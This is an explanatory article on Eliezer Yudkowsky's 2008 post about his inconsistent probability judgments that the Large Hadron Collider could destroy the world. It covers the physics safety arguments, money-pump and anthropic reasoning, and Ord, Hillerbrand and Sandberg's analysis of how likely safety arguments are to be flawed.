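# Yudkowsky's "Horrible LHC Inconsistency": how sure can we be that an experiment will not destroy the world?

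## Why was anyone putting odds on the Large Hadron Collider destroying the world?

"Horrible LHC Inconsistency" is a short post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 September 2008. In it he admits that three of his own judgments about the chance of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) destroying the world cannot all be right. He does not dispute the conclusion of the physicists who had declared the machine safe, and he thinks a campaign to shut it down would waste money and effort.

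The LHC is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the border between France and Switzerland, near Geneva. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built it to drive two beams of protons in opposite directions and smash them together. The design energy was 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam, or 14 TeV per collision, about seven times what the next most powerful collider could reach. CERN wanted to see particles that no laboratory had produced before, and some people asked whether one of them might be dangerous.

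### The three feared disasters

The question was older than the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law review article on the attempts to stop the collider in court, traces the public alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American* in July 1999. A reader named Walter Wagner worried that a new accelerator on Long Island, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel prize, replied that black holes were not credible. He then mentioned another hypothetical object, the strangelet, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Newspapers reported the idea anyway, and the laboratory's director had to commission a safety report.

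A strangelet would be a lump of matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks, whereas ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. Nobody has found one, and most theorists expect that any small strangelet would fall apart within about a nanosecond. The fear was that a stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract ordinary nuclei and convert them one after another, until the Earth had become a dense, dead ball about a hundred metres across. This fear extended to the LHC because it collides lead nuclei as well as protons. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which CERN commissioned before the start-up, compared the chance of making a strangelet in such a collision to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. The collisions reach more than a trillion degrees, and a strangelet would break up at a small fraction of that temperature.

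Vacuum decay would be worse, because it would not stop at the Earth. Physicists regard empty space as a physical state with its own energy, which may not be the lowest possible. If a violent collision tipped a tiny region into a lower-energy state, the resulting bubble might expand and destroy everything in its path, potentially the whole universe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined this possibility in 1983.

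Black holes were the main worry in 2008. If space has only its three familiar dimensions, gravity between particles is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. In 2001, however, several theorists worked out that gravity could become strong at LHC energies if space has extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, suggested that in that case the LHC might produce a black hole every second. Each would be far smaller than an atomic nucleus. People feared that one would settle inside the Earth and keep swallowing matter.

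### The cosmic ray argument and its gap

The standard reply to all three fears is that similar collisions happen naturally and have not destroyed the Earth. Cosmic rays are protons and heavier nuclei that reach the Earth from space at enormous speeds. A cosmic ray proton hitting a stationary proton in the atmosphere needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the energy of an LHC collision, and some carry a thousand times that.

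Ellis and colleagues calculated that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above that threshold strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, this comes to more than 3 × 10²² impacts. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the two main LHC detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the entire LHC programme on Earth about a hundred thousand times without destroying it. The Sun has ten thousand times the surface area, so it has survived the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes.

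The argument has a known gap. At the LHC, two beams collide head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so a heavy new particle can come out slowly. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving with the ray's momentum. A 14 TeV black hole made this way would start out within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, it could pass through the Earth in a twentieth of a second. A black hole made at the LHC might move below the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second and be trapped by its gravity.

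How much the gap matters depends on the disaster. For vacuum decay it hardly matters, because a bubble would expand wherever it formed. For strangelets it matters somewhat. Physicists usually point to the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, but a fast strangelet might break up in lunar rock before it slowed enough to do harm. Ellis and colleagues answered with RHIC's measurements of how fast collision products move. They also cited a separate argument that strangelets from collisions in interstellar space would have drifted into stars and blown them up, and that astronomers would have seen the explosions. This argument assumes that strangelets last long enough to reach a star. For black holes the gap is serious, and closing it took a paper of nearly a hundred pages.

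### Giddings and Mangano's safety case

CERN's previous safety report, from 2003, relied on black holes evaporating. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes radiate energy away, and that small ones do it fastest. But nobody had observed this radiation, and as Johnson recounts, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote in 2004 that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Unruh was one of the people who had done most to establish the effect. He later told a reporter that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN still needed an argument that would hold if they didn't.

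That argument came from a 2008 paper by Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Giddings was the theorist who had predicted a black hole per second, and Mangano worked at CERN.

They begin with the reasons to expect evaporation. They concede that Hawking's original derivation relies on some assumptions that look invalid, but other derivations reach the same result without them. More generally, a heavy object in quantum mechanics decays unless a conservation law forbids it, and no such law forbids the decay of a black hole formed from ordinary quarks. It should vanish in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

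Suppose that this is wrong and the black holes are stable. Most of them would initially have an electric charge, because the quarks that form them are charged. A charged object moving through rock loses energy at a well-measured rate, whatever it is made of. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop even those well above 100 TeV. Both would have been collecting them for billions of years, with no visible harm.

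This safeguard could fail if the black hole shed its charge. It could do so through the Schwinger mechanism, in which the intense electric field around the hole creates pairs of particles and antiparticles. But that process depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking's radiation, so someone who supposes that evaporation fails has some reason to suppose that discharge fails too. The hole would then keep its charge, and the Earth and Sun would stop it. Evaporation and stopping are therefore unlikely to fail together. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent physics in which black holes discharge but do not evaporate, though they allowed that existing knowledge "doesn't strictly rule out such a possibility".

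The rest of the paper deals with this leftover case, black holes that are both stable and neutral. Cosmic rays would send these straight through the Earth and the Sun, so the survival of either proves nothing. Giddings and Mangano asked instead how fast a trapped one would grow. The answer depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary weak one:

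- If the change comes below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the radius of an atom), a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will naturally last.
- If it comes above about 15 ångströms, white dwarfs settle the matter. These are burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. Cosmic rays would have seeded them with black holes and destroyed them long ago, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

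The two ranges overlap, so every value falls under at least one of them. With seven dimensions of spacetime, the Earth would last at least 6 billion years, while a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would be gone within 80 million. With six, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years, so the case for its safety depends on the evidence from stars. Neutron stars, which are denser than white dwarfs, provide a further check. Throughout, the two physicists pessimistically assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

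This argument is strong, but it depends on more assumptions than "cosmic rays have not hurt us". It requires models of how black holes slow down and absorb matter, as well as suitable stars. A strong magnetic field can drain cosmic rays of energy before they reach a star's surface, and in some scenarios only a white dwarf heavier than the Sun could stop the black holes. *The Black Hole Case* points out that the argument ultimately relied on eight particular white dwarfs.

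### What the public heard

The wording of the safety claims grew stronger outside the journals. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from such black holes. Ellis and colleagues saw no basis for any "conceivable threat" from the LHC. The committee of scientists that advises CERN's governing council then called the review "proof".

In a press release on 5 September 2008 (CERN, 2008), the director general, Robert Aymar, called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction". The chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, said the LHC was "perfectly safe" because nature had already carried out a hundred thousand LHC programmes on Earth. This is the simple version of the cosmic ray argument, which has a gap, and the press release did not mention white dwarfs. The year before, Engelen had told a journalist that CERN's officials were instructed to describe the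 probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

Brian Cox, a particle physicist at the University of Manchester who often appeared on British television, was ruder. He told the *Radio Times* that "anyone who thinks the LHC will destroy the world is a t**t". *Anyone who thinks the Large Hadron Collider will destroy the world*, a post on Overcoming Bias, objected that hardly anybody thought the LHC would certainly destroy the world. The people worth answering thought there was a very slim possibility and wanted someone to take it seriously. Several of them were academics at Oxford, and three had just given a conference talk on the subject.

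Wagner and Luis Sancho also sued in Honolulu to stop the collider from starting up. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics.

### From first beam to shutdown

Operators first steered a beam of protons all the way round the ring at 10.28 am on 10 September 2008, according to CERN's *The LHC starts up*. The machine broke nine days later, and CERN (2008) announced on 20 September that an electrical connection between two magnets had probably melted during a test without beam, letting a large amount of helium into the tunnel. CERN said repairs would take at least two months, and they took more than a year.

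The same day, Yudkowsky (2008) responded to the breakdown with a post, *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, in which he asked how many such mishaps in a row it would take before one suspected something other than bad luck. He tried to answer his own question, then posted "Horrible LHC Inconsistency" on 22 September. The LHC had not yet collided any protons.

The first collisions came in November 2009, at low energy. High-energy running began on 30 March 2010 with 3.5 TeV per beam, half the design energy, and upgrades raised this to 6.5 TeV by 2015. In 2012 the experiments found the Higgs boson, the particle they had mainly been looking for. CERN switched the collider off on 29 June 2026, after its third long run, to rebuild it for a much higher rate of collisions. It is due to restart in 2030.

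The world's survival is very weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky's figures were sensible in 2008, because someone who put the danger at one in a million and someone who put it at one in a billion would both have expected to survive.

### What a probability means here

In February 2010 a science journalist asked John Ellis, the first author of CERN's safety review, whether physicists should stop talking about doomsday in terms of statistics and just say there was no chance of it. Ellis replied, "I'm a scientist. We deal in probabilities" (Dacey 2010, *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*).

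These probabilities are degrees of belief, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly someone believes something given the evidence they have. They can't be frequencies, as with dice, because nobody can switch on a thousand colliders on a thousand Earths and count how many Earths survive. The laws of nature either allow the LHC to destroy the planet or they do not, and the uncertainty is in the people trying to find out. A careful person avoids a probability of zero because Bayes' rule, the usual rule for revising a belief, multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the new evidence, and zero times any such factor is still zero. Someone who started at zero would have to stay there even if the detectors found stable black holes.

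One test of a degree of belief is calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred different days is well calibrated if it rains on about ninety of them, and overconfident if it rains on only seventy. A hundred days is enough to expose an error of that size, but testing a claim to be wrong only once in a million times would require a record of millions of forecasts, which no physicist or blogger has.

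## Which three judgments clash, and do they really contradict each other?

"Horrible LHC Inconsistency" fills less than a page, and Yudkowsky never gives a figure in it for the chance that the LHC will destroy the world. He reports three reactions of his own, and each implies something about what the figure would be:

- He would much rather run the LHC than press a button with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. His probability for the LHC therefore seems to lie below one in a million.
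- He doubts that he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong, on average, about once. He would expect more mistakes than that, so his probability seems to lie above one in a million.
- If each attempt to run the machine had a known 50% chance of failing from natural causes, and it failed 20 times in a row, he would feel "a strong impulse" to bet on a 21st failure. This seems to put his probability close to one in a million, for reasons that take some arithmetic.

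The first two judgments had already appeared together in a July 2008 post. In September, Yudkowsky added the third, called the result a "triple inconsistency", and said he was not sure which way to resolve it.

### The button and the collider

The LHC and the button differ in benefit as well as risk. Physicists would learn from running the LHC, whereas the button can only destroy the world or do nothing. Someone could therefore put the LHC's risk a little above one in a million and still prefer to run it.

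This is only a partial explanation. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 6,700 deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later. Someone who would *much* rather run the LHC must either value the physics very highly or think the risk is well below one in a million.

We can also leave the benefits out of the comparison. Yudkowsky had written in July that the device alarmed him more than the LHC did, and that if he could prevent only one of them, he would prevent the device. One commenter took this to assume an LHC with no benefits, and imagined bored rogue physicists running the riskiest experiment they could think of. If the device is still more alarming than that LHC, the judgments still clash.

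Another commenter was alarmed by such a device mainly because somebody must have built a machine that can destroy the world, and machines sometimes go off by accident. That is a good reason to fear a real button, but the thought experiment can include accidents in the one-in-a-million chance.

### Why the million statements cause a contradiction

An author can, without contradiction, be 99% sure of each sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain mistakes. In a book of 5,000 sentences, a 1% chance of error in each adds up to 50 mistakes on average.

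Yudkowsky cannot avoid the contradiction in the same way. The expected number of false statements in a list is the sum of each statement's chance of being false. If each of a million statements has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being false, the sum is less than one. His judgment about the button therefore implies that he should expect less than one mistake, but he says he would make more.

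The clash remains even if the statements are connected. A single faulty physics theory might make a thousand of them false together. Then most lists would contain no mistakes and a few would contain many, but the average number of mistakes per list, which is what Yudkowsky was asked about, would be the same.

The contradiction depends on the other statements being as trustworthy as the one about the LHC. If he thinks the LHC is unusually safe, he can put its risk below one in a million and still expect several mistakes elsewhere in the list. But the question was about statements of *equal* authority, so to avoid the contradiction this way, he would have to say he had pictured weaker ones.

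### The money pump

A commenter who used the name Unknown turned this contradiction into a money pump, a series of trades that someone accepts one by one and that leave them where they began, only poorer. Unknown imagined a numbered list of a million statements, all of which Yudkowsky believes as firmly as the one about the LHC. With a small fee for each trade, the pump works like this:

1. Yudkowsky starts with a gamble. Someone will draw a number from one to a million and destroy the Earth if the statement with that number is false. He expects the list to contain more than one false statement, so he thinks the danger is above one in a million.
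2. He pays to swap this gamble for a lottery with exactly a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth. He doesn't mind if someone draws a number first and ignores it.
3. He is then offered a change that applies only if the number is 500,000. In that case there will be no lottery, and the Earth will be destroyed only if the LHC would have destroyed it. He pays for this too, since he prefers the LHC to the button.
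4. He pays for the same change at number 499,999, using another statement that he believes just as firmly, and then at every other number.

After the last trade, each number leads to its own statement, so he is back to the gamble he started with and has paid a million and one fees.

Each change at a single number lowers the danger by less than one in a trillion, because that number has only a one-in-a-million chance of coming up and the lottery that the change replaces is only a one-in-a-million risk. A million such changes therefore lower the danger by at most one in a million in total. No set of probabilities makes every trade in the circle an improvement.

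In the September post, Yudkowsky restated this using a portfolio of a million existential risks, each of which he had assigned a probability below one in a million. He would rather press the button than run a risk picked at random from the portfolio, but he would rather run any particular risk in it than press the button.

The money pump works only if two assumptions hold. The first is that Yudkowsky is equally confident in every statement. If he trusts some less than others, he can refuse the trade when their numbers come up, which breaks the cycle of trades. The second is that someone who prefers the LHC to the button must also prefer it when each is only one possible outcome of a larger gamble. Decision theorists call this the independence axiom, and some of them reject it. Rejecting it would let Yudkowsky avoid losing money to the pump, but his probabilities would still be inconsistent.

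### Twenty failures in a row

The LHC's breakdown on 19 September 2008 prompted the third reaction. Some people commented that the LHC was bound to fail, because if it had worked, nobody would be left to notice. Yudkowsky replied in "How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?" that this argument was premature, since the machine probably wouldn't have been colliding protons yet anyway. But he thought the argument might begin to make sense within weeks, if it could make sense at all.

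He connected it with an exercise from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which you decide how many times a coin must come up heads before you believe it is fixed. Two heads shouldn't convince you unless you were already suspicious, but you shouldn't need a hundred. Your answer shows how unlikely you thought a fixed coin was to begin with. Yudkowsky later told a puzzled reader that he considered the LHC risk infinitesimal, and that imaginary evidence was a way to put an approximate number on it.

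Suppose that if the LHC is deadly, survivors can only ever see it fail. A failure then has a probability of 1 if the LHC is deadly and 1/2 if it is harmless, so by Bayes' rule each failure doubles the odds that it is deadly. Twenty failures multiply them by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The results depend on the prior, the probability of a deadly LHC before any failures:

| Prior | Probability that the LHC is deadly after 20 failures | Probability of a 21st failure | Failures needed before "deadly" is more likely than not |
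|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.95% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% | 96% | 17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 51% | 76% | 20 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9% | 55% | 24 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 50.05% | 30 |

Yudkowsky would have good reason to bet on a 21st failure if his prior were one in a million, but almost none if it were one in a billion. His impulse to bet only sets a minimum for his prior, however, because someone who started at one in a thousand would also want to bet, and would have wanted to since about the tenth failure. The impulse suggests a prior of one in a million only if it starts at around 20 failures.

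Two of Yudkowsky's three reactions are consistent with each other. With a prior of one in 100,000, he would expect ten mistakes in a million statements, and in the coin case he would be eager to bet. Only his reaction to the button does not fit that prior.

Commenters got other answers by changing the numbers. One started from odds of a billion to one against the LHC being dangerous and assumed that a harmless LHC would fail one time in five. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five, so 13 failures bring them to about even. Another commenter allowed for some foul play and got about 30 failures.

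Sabotage is a serious complication. A third commenter thought a secret group was more likely to sabotage the LHC than the LHC was to destroy the world, and would therefore suspect sabotage first. Engineering faults may also have a common cause, so one failure makes the next more likely. Yudkowsky's post avoids both problems by stipulating a known 50% chance, "like a quantum coin". But after 20 heads in a row most people would doubt the stipulation, and that doubt could produce the impulse to bet without revealing anything about the LHC.

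### Do the failures count as evidence at all?

A commenter called simon objected that failures should not change anyone's mind about the danger, however many there were. An electrical connection between two magnets is no more likely to melt because the collisions would have been deadly. The probability of 20 failures in a row is 1 in 2²⁰ if the LHC is deadly and 1 in 2²⁰ if it is not. Writing D for "deadly" and F for the 20 failures, Bayes' rule gives:

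P(D | F) = P(D) × P(F | D) / P(F) = P(D)

The two probabilities of failure are equal, so they cancel and the prior is unchanged.

If there are about a million universes with a deadly LHC and a million times as many with a harmless one, 20 failures in a row will happen in about one of the deadly universes and about a million of the harmless ones. Nearly all the other deadly universes are destroyed. Someone who has seen 20 failures could be in any of the roughly million and one universes where they happened, and only about one of those is deadly, so the probability that the LHC is deadly is still about one in a million.

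The table shows a million-fold increase in the odds of danger because it leaves out the effect of survival. If the LHC is deadly, the chance of surviving 20 attempts is one in a million, so survival should reduce the odds of danger by a factor of a million. Given survival, the failures then raise the odds by the same factor.

Yudkowsky did this deliberately. He treated the probability of danger as the same before and after taking survival into account. When simon asked why, he said he was using "Self-Sampling without Self-Indication", and added that he knew it was wrong but had no better approach.

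Anthropic reasoning tries to allow for the fact that only survivors can observe the evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes two rules for doing this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you had been picked at random from some population of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence supports theories that make it more likely, which tends to favour theories with more observers.

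A commenter called Allan defended the update with a story. God puts ten people in red rooms, then flips a coin to decide whether to put ten million more in blue rooms. The red rooms stand for worlds where the LHC keeps failing, and the blue rooms for worlds where it works and people are alive to see it. You turn on the light and your room is red. On self-sampling alone, the chance of this would be about one in a million if the blue rooms were occupied, so you conclude that they are almost certainly empty. If you add self-indication, you start out favouring the more crowded possibility by a million to one. The two effects cancel, and the odds that the blue rooms are occupied return to 50:50.

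Simon replied that the answer would change if Zeus had separately created a zillion people in green rooms. Your red room would then be about equally surprising whichever way the coin landed, even though the green rooms have nothing to do with the coin. Self-sampling depends on whom you include in the population. For the LHC, the people in green rooms could be everyone who lived before it was switched on. If as many people lived before then as would live afterward, including them reduces the million-fold update to a factor of about two.

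Even this smaller update requires many worlds that all exist. With a single world, survival counts as evidence under self-sampling too. The blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* quotes the LHC argument and then works through a similar case, the Cold War. In its example, the chance of extinction from nuclear war was equally likely to be high (99%) or low (10%). People who find themselves alive afterwards should favour the low risk by 90 to 1, because 90% of low-risk worlds survive and only 1% of high-risk ones do. Self-sampling and self-indication both give this answer.

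The update also assumes that nobody could watch a deadly LHC working. That fits vacuum decay, but a black hole inside the Earth would take time to grow. One commenter mentioned an estimate of 27 years, long enough for people to see both the collisions and the results.

### Survival as evidence in the published literature

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made the same point about survival in 2005, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* Observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. They argued that our survival therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and Earth has just been extremely lucky.

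This also affects the cosmic ray argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), accept that the Earth's survival alone is not enough to show that colliders are safe. They note that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety report before Tegmark and Bostrom found the gap and used the Earth's age to fix it. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that the disasters are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart.

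In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. They argued that relying on the historical record makes us systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have left no one to study it.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he imagines Jill, a Martian who has been watching the Earth. Jill would have existed even if a supervolcano had wiped out life here, so she can plainly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, an Earthling, knows the same facts about the Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why this should affect the estimated risk. He says the opposing calculations take survival for granted instead of counting it as evidence,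 much as simon said about the LHC. By his method, the Earth's survival alone implies that vacuum decays are typically at least 4.5 billion years apart, which is more reassuring than Tegmark and Bostrom's figure.

Thomas admits that his argument relies on a contested choice about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. The wider dispute is also unresolved. Brewer and colleagues find problems with both of the usual rules and propose another. But simon's calculation needs only Bayes' rule and the assumption that a deadly collider is no more likely to break down than a harmless one. The million-fold update needs a special choice of observers, and Yudkowsky thought his own method was wrong. If the update is invalid, we can infer nothing about his prior from his impulse to bet, and the remaining contradiction is between his judgments about the button and the million statements.

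Yudkowsky had also asked whether, after 100 failures, it would make sense to keep the LHC ready and fire it only after nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. The idea was that survivors would find themselves only in worlds without such a crisis. The commenter Yvain imagined ten worlds, one of which will suffer a terrorist attack. Firing the LHC kills everyone in that world and leaves the other nine no better off.

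### What the LHC's safe running shows

The failures stopped, and from 2010 the LHC ran at high energy. This rules out the kind of deadly LHC in the coin calculation, which would destroy the world as soon as it worked. Even someone who does not count survival as evidence has to accept this, because nobody could have seen such a machine working.

It does not rule out a slow disaster, such as a black hole that takes thousands of years to grow, or a small random chance of disaster in each run. If each of the LHC's three long runs had carried a 50% chance of ending the world, people would have had only a one in eight chance of surviving all three, so on Thomas's view their survival is some evidence against a risk that high, but almost none against a risk as small as one in a million.

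## How far can a safety argument lower the odds of disaster?

In his July 2008 post, Yudkowsky criticized someone else's estimate. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had just said at a conference that nobody should take a tiny calculated risk at face value, because the calculation might be wrong.

### From a blog post to a journal article

Toby Ord began the discussion in April 2008 with *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. He quoted odds of about 1 in 50 million that the LHC would destroy the Earth by making a strangelet, and objected that such odds assume the physics behind them is right. A physicist of the 1880s who trusted Newton would have seen no chance of an experiment curving space and time, and would have ruled out lasers too. Physicists in 2008 already knew that relativity and quantum mechanics do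 not fit together, and CERN was spending more than 3 billion euros to find out more. Ord thought the real chance of disaster was impossible to calculate precisely, but much higher than the official one.

Anders Sandberg asked in the comments what CERN's risk assessment should then contain. Ord replied that he wanted CERN to be honest about the figures' weaknesses and to ask scientists to challenge the figures. Sandberg was more sceptical at this stage, and suggested in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) that the practical answer was "to muddle on, a bit cautiously".

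The programme of the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference (2008) lists a joint talk by Rafaela Hillerbrand, Sandberg and Ord, "Probing the Improbable", on Sunday 20 July. Yudkowsky lectured there earlier that morning. According to Ronald Bailey's report for the magazine Reason, *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* (2008), Ord gave the talk and concluded that the LHC should not be switched on, and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano "objected furiously".

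Yudkowsky criticised the talk later that month in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* and returned to his own inconsistency in September. The written paper appeared only in October, so he was criticising what he had heard in Oxford. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg published the journal version in 2010. In the paper, which is milder than the talk, they ask for more analysis and answer several objections like his.

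### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the safety argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is not. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so P(X) is the sum of P(X and A) and P(X and ¬A). The definition of conditional probability turns each of these into a product:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

A safety report provides only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The blogger Scott Alexander later described how this differs from P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*.

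The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if the argument were flawed, again with a chance of one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be about a thousand times more likely that the report had been wrong than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred. Lowering the reported figure would barely reduce the total. Even if the reported figure were zero, so that P(X|A) was zero, the total would still be one in a million.

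The formula therefore limits what a single argument can achieve. If the argument fails, you are roughly back to whatever you would have believed without it. An argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure can then lower the odds of disaster by a factor of about a thousand at most, however small its own figure is. The result depends heavily on the starting point. With the same report and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw:

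| Chance of disaster if the argument fails | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

A reader called Randall made a similar point when the security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). If Randall published a paper arguing that no pink unicorn would impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled would not be one in 10,000. A flaw in a proof of safety only means that nobody has proved safety. Ord and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the chance that the argument is wrong by P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if it is wrong, but the unicorn example shows how small P(X|¬A) can be.

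Doubt about an argument can also make a disaster look less likely, if the argument gave it a very high probability. Here it raises the estimate, because almost any value of P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, is higher than one in a billion. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. An extra chance of one in 100,000 doubles a risk of 0.001%, but it raises a 10% risk only to 10.001%.

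### How often do arguments fail?

*Probing the Improbable* divides the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model applies that theory to particular bodies with particular positions and speeds, and leaves out whatever seems not to matter, such as the other planets. The calculation then produces a number. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, and calculation errors are independent of the other two kinds:

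P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, but it can be adequate for predicting an asteroid's path. This weakens Ord's original point about the 1880s, because a theory can be false without being wrong about the danger being assessed.

His example of a model failure is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics, but their model left out the reactions that supplied most of the energy, those of lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody then knew about the heat from radioactive decay.

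To estimate how often people make mistakes in calculations, the three authors looked at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right. Across several studies, staff made mistakes with about 5% of the drugs they gave, and 15 to 40% of those mistakes were in the dose, so roughly 1 to 2% of doses were wrong. Risk analysts are probably more careful and have more time, but the authors doubted that they were many orders of magnitude better. They suggested a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

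They also looked at retractions in the medical database MEDLINE, whose journals had retracted about one paper in 16,000. One statistical analysis estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error could be higher.

This evidence supports the claim that the chance of a flaw is far above one in a billion, but it does not give a good figure for the LHC, because medical research differs from particle physics and many mistakes do not invalidate a paper's conclusion. Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that physicists had scrutinised the LHC safety papers much more closely than an average article.

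### Two collider safety cases

The safety argument for RHIC, the earlier collider on Long Island, shows how doubts add up in a long argument. In 1999, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz calculated that the chance of RHIC making a deadly strangelet was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. They based this on the fact that astronomers do not see strangelets blowing up large numbers of stars. Over ten years, the limit comes to 1 in 50 million, the figure in Ord's blog post.

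Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in the reasoning. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

That is more than a million times the yearly bound. But 0.3% is the chance of a mistake, while the bound is on the chance that the world ends, which is very unlikely even if there is a mistake. The bound is also only an upper limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent stressed that the calculations were consistent with a true risk of zero.

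Kent was nonetheless unhappy with the reassurances. A risk of 1 in 50 million, multiplied by 6 billion people, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and he thought it clear that no government would authorise RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent also criticised Brookhaven's own safety report for saying that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". That comment was withdrawn.

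The survivorship gap, which Tegmark and Bostrom found five years after RHIC began running, was a flaw in the model. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrected it by starting from an upper limit of about one naturally caused catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature triggers such catastrophes at least a thousand times as often as the collider would. Dividing the limit by a thousand gave a risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

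Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that Tegmark and Bostrom's repair, which relies on the Earth's late formation, contained "a fundamental error". Their inference fails if disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, because a planet that formed late is then just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early. It works only for disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming, which include vacuum decay but not black holes or strangelets. Kent added that on cautious assumptions the natural risk might be ten times the collider's rather than a thousand times.

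Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes in their first version. Their revised paper uses the survival of other planets and stars to bound the risk from black holes and strangelets, and still uses the Earth's formation date to bound the risk from vacuum decay. It also keeps the figure of 10⁻¹², assuming that the factor of a thousand is correct. So experts had missed errors in a safety case and then in its correction, though none of those errors revealed an actual danger.

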